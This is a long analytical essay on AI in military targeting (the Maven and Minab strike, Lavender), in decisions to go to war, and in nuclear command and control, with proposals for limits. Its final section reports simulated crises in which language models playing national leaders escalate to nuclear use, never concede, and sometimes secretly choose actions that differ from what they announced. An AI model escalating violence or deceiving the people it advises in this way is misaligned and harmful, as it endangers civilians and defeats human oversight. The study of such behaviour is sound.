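Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in them, according to the Los Angeles Times. It also says there is no evidence that its software failed. Two people familiar with the contracts confirmed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. Even if Palantir is right about its own responsibility, some of Maven's users thought the software checked the data for faults, which Palantir had never promised it would do.

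The Pentagon began its full investigation in March but had not published the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Officials said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The public account of what went wrong inside Central Command therefore comes largely from anonymous officials.

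A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### Bad recommendations, thin reviews and permissive rules

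People who blame AI for deaths like these may be objecting to any of three problems. The recommendation may be bad because the target's file is wrong. The officer's review may be too cursory to count as judgement. Or the rules of engagement may be too permissive, so that an attack is wrong even if the target is a real fighter and the officer has studied the file carefully.

At Minab the recommendation was bad and the review was thin, but nobody claims that a rule allowed American forces to bomb a school. The officers who described Lavender alleged bad recommendations, thin review and a permissive rule, and the rule may have been the worst of the three. Suppose an army bombs 100 suspected junior fighters at home and each strike kills 15 bystanders, as the rule allows. If 10 of the suspects were civilians, 1,510 civilians die. Perfect software, or a reviewer who caught every mistake, would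 have prevented 10 of the strikes and 160 of the deaths, but the rule would still have allowed the other 1,350.

AI can still make a permissive rule deadlier by supplying more targets to apply it to. Ben Daniel recounts that two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. On this account, slow target approval had limited the bombing, and AI helped remove that limit. Ben Daniel concludes that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, but his own story makes that less certain. In it, Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings, and a government with that attitude might have bombed as heavily with a worse list.

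### Limits on scores, reviews and tempo

The IDF says it already bans nominating people as targets by software score alone. Such a ban achieves little if a glance at the file counts as further evidence. A stricter rule would require at least one piece of evidence that the software had not used. That evidence would have to concern what the person does, such as carrying weapons or commanding fighters, rather than whom the person knows. This rule would have made no difference at Minab, where the target was a building on an old list.

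In both cases, an army could require reviewers to see the original intelligence and its date, write down why the target is lawful, and spend a minimum time on each target. The minimum time is the easiest of these requirements to enforce but also the easiest to evade, since a reviewer can wait ten minutes and then approve the target without examining the evidence. The army would need to test reviewers with deliberately wrong recommendations to find out whether the extra time helps them catch errors.

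A cap on tempo would prevent people from being given more targets than they can review. At 20 minutes per target, 42 people could review about 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The United States could have met that cap on 28 February because it chose the date of the attack and a school building is stationary. An army under rocket fire has a stronger reason to act quickly, so the cap should exempt targets that are about to attack, but not a junior fighter asleep at home.

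Speed did not win the war with Iran, though commanders will object that a slower start gives the enemy time to recover. The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a cap could have made that harder if the Pentagon had too few reviewers. American forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and in July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

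Audit records could settle part of the dispute over Gaza. If the IDF's logs show when an analyst opened each file, what the analyst looked at and how many civilian deaths the commander expected, an outside investigator could find out whether 20-second reviews were common. But someone outside the chain of command has to receive the records. The Pentagon has investigated Minab for months, and the victims' families still have no official explanation.

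A duty to re-verify old data is the limit that best fits Minab. Every entry on a target list could carry the date somebody last confirmed it, and the software could block an attack if that date is too old. The reviewer would then have to get a recent image and search every relevant database, including the one where the analyst recorded the changes in 2019. The same duty should cover estimates of civilian harm. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli army had put online, apparently by mistake. The data seemed to come from the army's systems for tracking evacuations and planning attacks, and the population figures matched a ten-year-old census.

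None of these limits would prevent the 1,350 deaths in the example. That would require both a stricter rule on expected civilian harm and someone to add up the expected deaths across all attacks. Ben Daniel argues that once an army produces targets by the thousand, examining attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result. A running total would not show how many deaths are too many, but a senior commander or minister would have to justify 1,500 expected deaths at once, instead of 100 officers each justifying 15.

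### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

Better data handling could also prevent deaths, and Minab is the best example. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing satellite images or doing a simple internet search would have revealed the school. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

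This is a good argument for using AI in targeting. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and once software can check a building against recent images and public maps within minutes, it is hard to see how an army could justify skipping the check. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely get such tools because they rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that only copies what staff already do will repeat those errors faster.

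The benefit could disappear if commanders trust the software more and so order more strikes. Ben Daniel says the same thing happened when Israel's bombs became more accurate, and the number of unintended deaths grew. The benefit could also disappear if reviewers check less. Some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag old intelligence before Palantir had built that function, and now that it exists, they can more easily justify not checking for themselves.

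Armies can learn whether the software saves more people than it endangers only by going back to find out whom they killed. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody does this. The IDF says its strike assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. Those reviews would be useful evidence about AI only if they recorded which targets the software had suggested and how many of those were wrong.

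## The decision to go to war

The missiles that hit the school in Minab were part of a war that political leaders had decided to start. Better checks on targets might have saved the children, but they would not have affected whether the war itself was justified. That question falls under the rules on resort to force. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two ways AI can enter the decision to go to war. In the first, automated self-defence, a system detects an apparent attack and responds with force by itself. In the second, a decision-support system gives leaders forecasts or recommendations, and the leaders decide.

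Toni Erskine, a political theorist at the Australian National University (ANU), led a project on both from 2022 to 2025. According to her and Miller, a consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested software that anticipates enemy attacks, and intelligence agencies already use AI to gather and analyse material that reaches leaders. They accept that a direct role for AI in decisions to start wars is still speculative, but think it is imminent. They also complain that diplomats have seldom discussed limiting it, partly because advice to a cabinet doesn't look like part of an attack.

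### From just cause to the chance of winning

AI can help establish the facts behind a just cause, such as who fired a missile or whether troops are gathering at a border, but it cannot settle whether those facts justify a war. One experiment gives some reason not to ask a language model that question. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini five invented crises and varied seven facts in each, such as the expected number of deaths. The model answered each of the 640 resulting versions 100 times, on a scale from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

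The average score was 35.5 for an air campaign to protect a city from a massacre and 32.7 for seizing a neighbour's capital because the neighbour was moving towards a rival alliance. Strong public support at home, which is not a just-war criterion, raised the score by about 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by about 23. High civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four costs. The models are several generations old, and the question asked about an "invasion", which is a poor description of the air campaign. Even so, a government that asks a model whether to fight should first find out which factors change its answer.

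Right intention depends on leaders' motives, which software cannot supply. A leader who wants a war can also use AI to create a pretext, by changing a forecast's assumptions and rerunning it until it gives the desired result. AI has more to offer on proportionality. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) point to its ability to predict outcomes and compare the risks of competing choices, so it might estimate deaths, refugees or food shortages better than a hurried staff. But somebody still has to decide how much risk to foreign civilians is acceptable to protect people at home.

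Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, expects AI to worsen judgments about a war's prospect of success, even though this looks like the criterion best suited to machine forecasting. He admits that the human record is dismal. In February 2022, for example, Russian and Western experts widely predicted that Russia would quickly overwhelm Ukraine. Equipment, money and terrain are easy to measure, but wars also depend on will, morale and luck. "Success" has no common scale either. For Ukraine it could mean surviving as an independent state, recovering the land lost since 2022 or retaking Crimea, and the odds of each are different.

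More fundamentally, Renic worries that leaders will stop asking what success means. American officials in Vietnam counted enemy dead and underestimated how long the other side would keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, a forecast of quick victory for NATO would have been correct, but the country then fell apart and slave markets appeared. Renic wants leaders to keep a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited and that force cannot remedy every injustice. He thinks fast, confident advice from machines would weaken this awareness.

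Vietnam and Libya show that a "probability of success" means little until somebody has defined success, including what happens after the fighting. Both wars went wrong without AI, so they don't show that software causes this mistake. A planner could even have asked a model what Libya would look like five years after the war.

### Last resort

AI could help leaders look for alternatives to war by finding similar disputes that ended peacefully, or by suggesting compromises that neither side has considered. It is much less able to determine when diplomacy has failed, because that depends partly on what the leaders are still willing to offer.

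The difficulty is greatest in a preventive war, in which one state attacks another to remove a threat that is not yet imminent. Suppose state A thinks its neighbour B is building missiles for an attack within two years. A's software estimates a 70% chance of that attack if A does nothing. The attack would kill 50,000 people. A strike on B's factories now would remove the threat but kill 20,000.

| A's choice | Chance that B attacks | Expected deaths |
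|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70% | 35,000 |
| Strike the factories | 0% | 20,000 |
| Offer B a security guarantee in return for inspections | 30% | 15,000 |

The strike saves 15,000 lives compared with doing nothing, but it leads to 5,000 more deaths than the offer would, so it fails the test of last resort. If A's staff never ask the software about an offer, the briefing will contain only the first two rows and the war will look justified.

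Erskine calls this kind of danger the "risk of predicted permissibility". In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of the ANU project's policy recommendations, Erskine describes it as bringing unwarranted certainty, and the appearance of a single answer, into a complex judgement. In the example, the strike causes fewer deaths than doing nothing only if the chance of an attack is above 40%. If the evidence supports anything from 30% to 85%, it doesn't settle even that comparison, but the president can't tell this from the "70%" on the slide.

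A forecast like this is also very hard to check. If A strikes, nobody will find out whether B would have attacked, so the software's accuracy cannot be established in cases where leaders acted on its warnings. Waiting a month would bring new information, and a strike cannot be undone. Renic adds that people tend to prefer action to inaction even when acting makes no sense, as when football goalkeepers dive for a penalty they could have saved by standing still. He fears that working through a screen will strengthen this tendency, which would matter most for limited strikes that might grow into a war.

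### Seeing the other side's fear

The same software could make war less likely. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who contributed to the ANU project, note that frightened states can look aggressive. If state A holds military exercises because it fears state B, and B orders missiles because it fears the exercises, each will take the other's behaviour as proof of hostility. Leaders need "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that their own actions helped to cause that fear.

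Wheeler and Holmes argue that AI could strengthen this ability by searching large amounts of past and current data for patterns that analysts overlook. For example, it might find that B's last four missile orders each came soon after a large exercise by A. A's leaders would then have a reason to consider the security guarantee in the table's last row. Wheeler and Holmes develop the idea through thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials. They don't want AI to replace diplomats, and they warn that relying on it too heavily could displace the face-to-face contact that builds trust.

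Another contributor, the philosopher Karina Vold, gives further reasons for optimism. According to Erskine and Miller, she thinks software could help commanders narrow down and picture their options, and could offset the effects of exhaustion. A tired president may well judge better with such help.

This case is persuasive about advice, but it rests on little evidence. Thought experiments about past crises benefit from hindsight, since we know that the Soviet Union did not attack. The pattern in B's missile orders would also fit an aggressor that used A's exercises as an excuse. If A's leaders wrongly decide that B is only frightened, they may wait and lose 50,000 people.

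A suggestion that B is afraid needs less proof than a recommendation to bomb B, because A can often easily test the suggestion. For example, A could postpone its next exercise and watch whether B's missile orders slow down. A can do this only if it has time to wait, so the option of testing is a much better argument against a preventive war than against responding to an attack in progress.

### Who has the authority

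A computer lacks the authority to declare war, as does a foreign professor who predicts wars better than any cabinet. This objection to letting a machine start a war therefore holds however accurate its predictions are. But people with authority can sometimes delegate it. For example, governments already let a ship's captain return fire without calling the capital.

In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), the American lawyer Ashley Deeks examines automated self-defence. States may come to think they need it because some attacks, such as those with hypersonic missiles, leave people too little time to respond. But a government that lets a system initiate force may in effect have delegated the decision to start a war. Whether a leader may do so depends partly on domestic law, and Deeks wants each state to check its law before it introduces such a system. The US Constitution gives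 Congress the power to declare war, so a president who hands the decision to a machine may be giving away a power that belongs partly to Congress.

Whether an autonomous weapon could start a war depends largely on what it is allowed to do. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles is unlikely to start one, but a system that also fires at the launcher can kill another state's soldiers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) quotes a scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet at the border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off, and the Russian robot detects the shots. If the robot is allowed to shoot back, the accident could lead to fighting between Russia and a NATO member before any officer understands what happened.

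A parliament could vote in advance to let a system strike back after a certain kind of attack. That might meet the just-war requirement of right authority, but it could not meet the requirement of last resort, because nobody can know beforehand whether a phone call would be enough to prevent further fighting when the attack comes. A captain who returns fire can at least consider whether the other ship fired by accident.

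### When a machine starts a war by mistake

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. It does not address cases where a state sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. In the recommendations that Erskine collected, Deeks calls the law on this question "nascent". She concludes that an attack launched through an AI error will probably be unlawful unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, or has another excuse that international law recognises.

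She tests this on three imaginary cases. In one the system is badly built, in another a foreign state has tampered with its data, and in the third two states' systems provoke each other. In that third case, one state's unmanned submarines fire warning shots, the other's cannot interpret the shots as a signal, and the exchange escalates.

Whether the mistake was reasonable depends on how careful the state was beforehand. Deeks recommends protecting the system against tampering, making contractors disclose the training data and the system's limits, and testing it against allied systems that play the enemy. A state that bought submarines without asking what data they were trained on would struggle to argue that its mistake was reasonable. As such submarines become common, it will also be harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen a clash between them.

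Even a good legal excuse may not prevent a war, and the families of drowned sailors are unlikely to care that the software had passed its tests. Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, and she advises states to hesitate before using systems that are no more accurate than people. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* raises the possibility that a state would retaliate mostly to punish its rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision.

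### Leaders who blame the software

Erskine's other risk, "misplaced responsibility", is that leaders who still make the formal decision will treat the software as if it could bear responsibility for it. Suppose A's president has doubts about attacking B, but the software recommends a strike before winter and the staff describe it as the only neutral adviser. The president approves the strike. The factories turn out to have made fertiliser, and the president tells parliament that the software got it wrong. But the president could have refused to approve the strike, and software cannot resign or stand trial.

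Some evidence suggests that soldiers would be less deferential. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting tool. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when many civilians might die. However, a politician might follow the software in order to blame it for the decision, and the study did not test that motive.

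Parliament and the public also need to be able to judge the decision. Bianca Baggiarini, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues that technical transparency must not come at the expense of social and political transparency. A government could publish all of its AI system's code and still not explain why it thought the war was worth fighting. A British inquiry was later able to examine the government's stated reasons for joining the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Erskine and Miller fear that a state whose decision rests on an opaque system may be unable to explain that decision, even internally.

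Sarah Logan, also at ANU, points out that officials produce records of their deliberations, which investigators can use after an unjust war. If software replaces some of those discussions, the records will have gaps. According to Erskine and Miller, she suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that a court could still hold people to account without a complete record.

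The choice of supplier can matter too. In Chupilkin's experiment, the average score in favour of invading ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A defence ministry that switched models could change the advice its leaders receive about war, and voters would have no way of knowing.

### Experts and officers

Jenny Davis, a sociologist who contributed to the ANU project, wants governments to prohibit the automation of resort-to-force decisions. She also thinks it is inadequate to leave these decisions to people whose skills are mainly technical. She wants senior officers and intelligence specialists to make the core decisions, with enough training in AI to understand its output. For instance, a specialist on another country might know that its army always moves troops in the spring, and so discount an AI warning that an engineer would pass on.

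Experts who knew a great deal about Russia's army wrongly predicted that Ukraine would collapse. Because expertise does not guarantee accurate forecasts, governments also need people whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested what would make senior officers trust such software. In October 2023, he ran a conjoint experiment on officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, varying nine features of an AI system at random to find out how much each one affected trust. Each officer read nine descriptions of a system and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the effect of changing some of the features.

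| Feature | Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Purpose | From strikes to gathering intelligence | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths reduced trust far more than anything else in the table. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. Whether China, Russia or an American ally also had the technology made little difference, which is surprising given how often people justify military AI by citing an arms race. Officers who thought that Congress should approve military AI trusted it more, by 0.14, though the evidence for this effect was weak.

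Lushenko presents these as findings about strategic decisions, but the officers had to imagine "a large war involving the United States" that was already under way. They were judging a new military technology for use in that war, and nobody asked them whether AI should advise a president on starting one. Lushenko thinks their attitudes carry over from the battlefield to strategy, and he suggests that anyone who doubts this repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. The results show that these officers would not trust just any system that promised victory, but cannot show whether the systems they did trust were trustworthy.

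### A ban on automated war, and conditions on advice

The principles of right authority and last resort together justify a ban on systems that start a war by themselves. The ban should cover any automated attack on another state's territory or forces, even in response to an apparent attack, but it should allow machines to shoot down incoming weapons. If a state came under cyberattack, its software could block the intruder and disconnect the damaged network, but a person would have to approve any destructive counterattack.

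The ban helps an enemy that strikes fast, because the enemy's launcher may fire again while people are deciding whether to hit it, and military planners will object for this reason. But a state can reduce that danger by adding interceptors and spreading out its forces, and it avoids the risk of starting a war over an accident. If a war has already begun, the ban no longer applies, and the army can use whatever the conduct-of-war rules allow.

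A ban on advice would be much harder to defend. It would stop leaders from using software that might reveal an adversary's fear, and no outsider could tell whether they had obeyed. Regulating how they use it makes more sense. Every forecast that supports a war should include its range of uncertainty, a definition of success and an estimate of what at least one serious peaceful offer would achieve. A separate team should use the same data to argue that the adversary is acting out of fear. The government should keep both the questions its staff asked the software and the answers, so that a later inquiry can find out whether anyone asked about the offer.

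If the law gives the legislature a say, its members should see the main assumptions before they vote, in secret if necessary. The leader should also have to defend the war without citing the software's recommendation as a reason. A leader who cites only a model's 70% estimate of success has not explained to parliament why a 30% chance of failure was acceptable with 20,000 lives at stake.

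## Nuclear weapons and simulated crises

A government considering an ordinary war usually has days or weeks to question its software's advice, but a leader who hears that nuclear missiles are on the way may have only a few minutes. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. Officers spend part of that time checking the alarm. Much of the decision may therefore depend on satellites, software and officers the leader has never met.

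### From the sensor to the launch

Suppose a satellite detects a flash of heat over another country's missile fields. Six steps lead from that flash to a nuclear launch, and AI could be used in each. In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). The last column of the table applies that principle.

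| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Does the principle apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites look for hot exhaust and radars track objects | Filter out sunlight, clouds and noise | No |
| Early warning | The system reports a possible attack | Classify the signal as a missile and estimate its target | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the alarm is real | Combine all the sensors into one level of confidence | No |
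| Advice | Staff present the leader with options | Rank the options and predict the enemy's reaction | No |
| Authorisation | The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons, or doesn't | Give the order | Yes |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Fire without an order | Yes |

Suppose the software reports that an attack is 98% certain, recommends firing the land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them, and shows that six minutes remain. The president agrees. A human has made the decision, as the principle requires, but the president could not check the 98% figure and had little reason to think anyone else could.

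AI is already entering the earlier steps. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in October 2026 that it was spreading into early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance. He said it was hard to say at which point people would lose control (Boston 25 News). Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that the United States and China both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, even though they agreed on the principle (The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

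### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

Petrov's job was the assessment step, judging whether the alarm was real, and he could not have launched anything himself. The Lima principle would therefore allow a computer to replace him.

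He later gave several reasons for his judgement. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, but the system had reported only five. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He was still unsure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

A programmer could have turned Petrov's first reason into a rule to distrust any attack with only a few missiles. But that rule would have missed the false alarm of 9 November 1979, when American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers found the mistake by checking with the satellites and radars directly, which software could also do. Petrov's suspicion of the whole system is harder to automate, because engineers cannot list every way the system might go wrong. They also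 have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train or test the software on, only missile tests and simulations. Because real attacks are so rare, nearly all the alarms from even a very accurate system would be false.

One good decision doesn't prove that people are reliable. Another officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine, and Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log, which could discourage other officers from questioning an alarm. But Petrov had reason to doubt the alarm because he could compare the satellites' report with other evidence. If modern software merged the satellite and radar data into a single figure, such as "96% likely to be an attack", an officer might never learn that the radars had detected nothing. A state that uses AI for early warning should therefore keep at least one type of sensor separate from it and show officers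 the raw data.

### The case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists have argued for removing people from one nuclear decision altogether, the decision to retaliate. Their argument is about deterrence:

1. A state deters a nuclear attack by making the enemy expect retaliation.
2. An enemy that could kill the state's leaders and cut their communications might hope to escape retaliation.
3. A machine that retaliates by itself would remove that hope.
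4. So the machine makes a nuclear attack less likely.

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter. By most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker. The third premise also has some experimental support. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

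A better argument for such a machine is that it could give leaders time to check whether an alarm is real. If they know retaliation will follow even if they die, they don't have to launch as soon as the alarm sounds.

However, the machine might also retaliate for an attack that never happened. Suppose that it cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack from 0.2% to 0.1%. If a war that starts by mistake would be just as bad, the machine is worth having only if the yearly chance $f$ that it launches by mistake is below 0.1%. But after $n$ years without a mistaken launch, the most that anyone could conclude with 95% confidence is roughly

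$$f < \frac{3}{n}$$

so it would take about 3,000 years of faultless operation to show that the machine was safe enough. Engineers can simulate false alarms much faster than that, but only the kinds they have thought of.

States can also get the benefits of automatic retaliation in other ways. Submarines that an enemy cannot find will survive a first strike, and a government can decide in advance who takes over if the leader dies. Both let leaders wait before launching and leave the decision to a person, who may conclude that killing millions of people would now achieve nothing. An enemy might count on that person's mercy, which is why some strategists prefer an automatic system. A small nuclear power without submarines has fewer alternatives, but it can still hide mobile missiles and name successors. Automatic retaliation is a good candidate for a red line because its benefit is uncertain,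 other arrangements provide most of it, and nobody could test the system well enough to rule out a catastrophe.

### What states have agreed

The Lima statement was the first of its kind between the United States and China, but it contains no definitions and no way to verify compliance. France and Britain have gone further, saying they will keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends this commitment to assessment and advice, and arguably to early warning.

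The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, quotes both statements. The Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons. The demand covers whole systems as well as the final decision, but the Assembly doesn't specify whether a person must check each alarm or what that person must be able to see.

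The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). No nuclear-weapon state supported it, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

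The United States, Britain and France had all promised human control in some form, so their votes against the resolution do not imply support for letting machines launch missiles. American diplomats had complained that a separate resolution on military AI might lead to centralised global control of the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote on nuclear systems as part of the same outlook. The votes suggest that these governments will state a principle voluntarily but object when other states demand it of them.

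Before their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, officials from the United States, China and Russia discussed a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command systems, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. Russia was wary that formal limits could restrict its military freedom of action. The declaration of 19 November repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). None of the four points that Beijing published mentions AI (HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*).

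The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that President Donald Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026)). This would cover conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones. But it is one official's account of a conversation, and "involved" could describe a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

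On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned specifically about AI in early warning, command and communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Their own promises of human control mostly cover the last steps before a weapon is used, and the states that most clearly named the earlier steps have no nuclear weapons.

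### Limits on attacks and alarms

Two members of a US–China dialogue on AI and national security have proposed limits on AI that extend to attacks on nuclear command systems. In work published in 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

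Suppose an AI system that defends American military networks traces an intruder to a Chinese computer and disables it. The computer also carries data from China's warning radars, and some screens in Beijing go blank. Officers there cannot tell whether this is an accident or the start of a first strike. Both proposals would bar software from launching such a cyberattack on its own.

An attack on a nuclear command system would look the same on the defenders' screens whether an American general or an AI had ordered it. Requiring a human order prevents some accidents, but it does not make a deliberate attack any less alarming. The safer rule would forbid all peacetime attacks on these systems, whether a human or an AI starts them. It would be hard to enforce, because spying on a network can look like preparing to attack it, and because the same networks may serve conventional forces. Even so,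 states have no good reason to risk such an attack in peacetime.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government can tell the other that an attack was unauthorised or is still under investigation. But a hotline works only if someone answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says China's leaders may need days to agree on a response. The Straits Times reported that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

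Benjamin Zala, who contributed to the Australian National University project on AI and the resort to force, proposes limiting what AI-assisted warning data may be used for. Such a limit could forbid a state from launching weapons because of an AI-assisted alarm alone, while still allowing leaders to take shelter or officers to check another sensor in response. It could also forbid a state from using the data to track the other side's missile launchers for a first strike, since an enemy that thinks its launchers are always in view has a reason to use them early.

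No outsider could easily verify either restriction. A state that relies on missiles in fixed silos would also resist the first restriction, since it might lose them if it waited to launch. But the first restriction protects the state that adopts it from starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. A government could therefore adopt it without waiting for its rivals, at least if it has submarines that would survive an attack.

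Governments can also give warning officers better information. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm because Norway's notice of the launch never reached the radar crew. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recommends that the United States, China and Russia agree to notify one another before certain missile and space launches, and that China set up a nuclear risk reduction centre like the round-the-clock centres in Washington and Moscow. China gave notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026 without any new treaty. Such notices give officers, with or without AI, separate evidence that helps them recognise a false alarm.

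### Language models as nuclear leaders

None of these limits covers the advice step, where language models could most easily be used. Researchers have studied how these models behave in simulated crises by having them play national leaders.

In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, all now long out of date, run eight imaginary countries. Several models tended to escalate, and in rare cases they deployed nuclear weapons.

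Payne ran a more elaborate game in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two imaginary countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each had a score that the models could not see.

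Payne used these scores to define four levels of nuclear escalation. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Signalling (125 or more) | "Tactical use" (450 or more) | "Strategic threat" (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

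The second level, "tactical use", covers every score of 450 or above. A score of 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, and 575 and 725 are larger nuclear attacks, but 850 is a threat against cities and 950 is a final warning. Three times, a model made such a threat when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. Payne's best-known result, that 95% of games reached tactical use, may therefore include some in which nobody used a nuclear weapon.

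The last column includes moves the models didn't choose, because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves also rarely made the opponent back down. The opponent chose a less aggressive action after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves.

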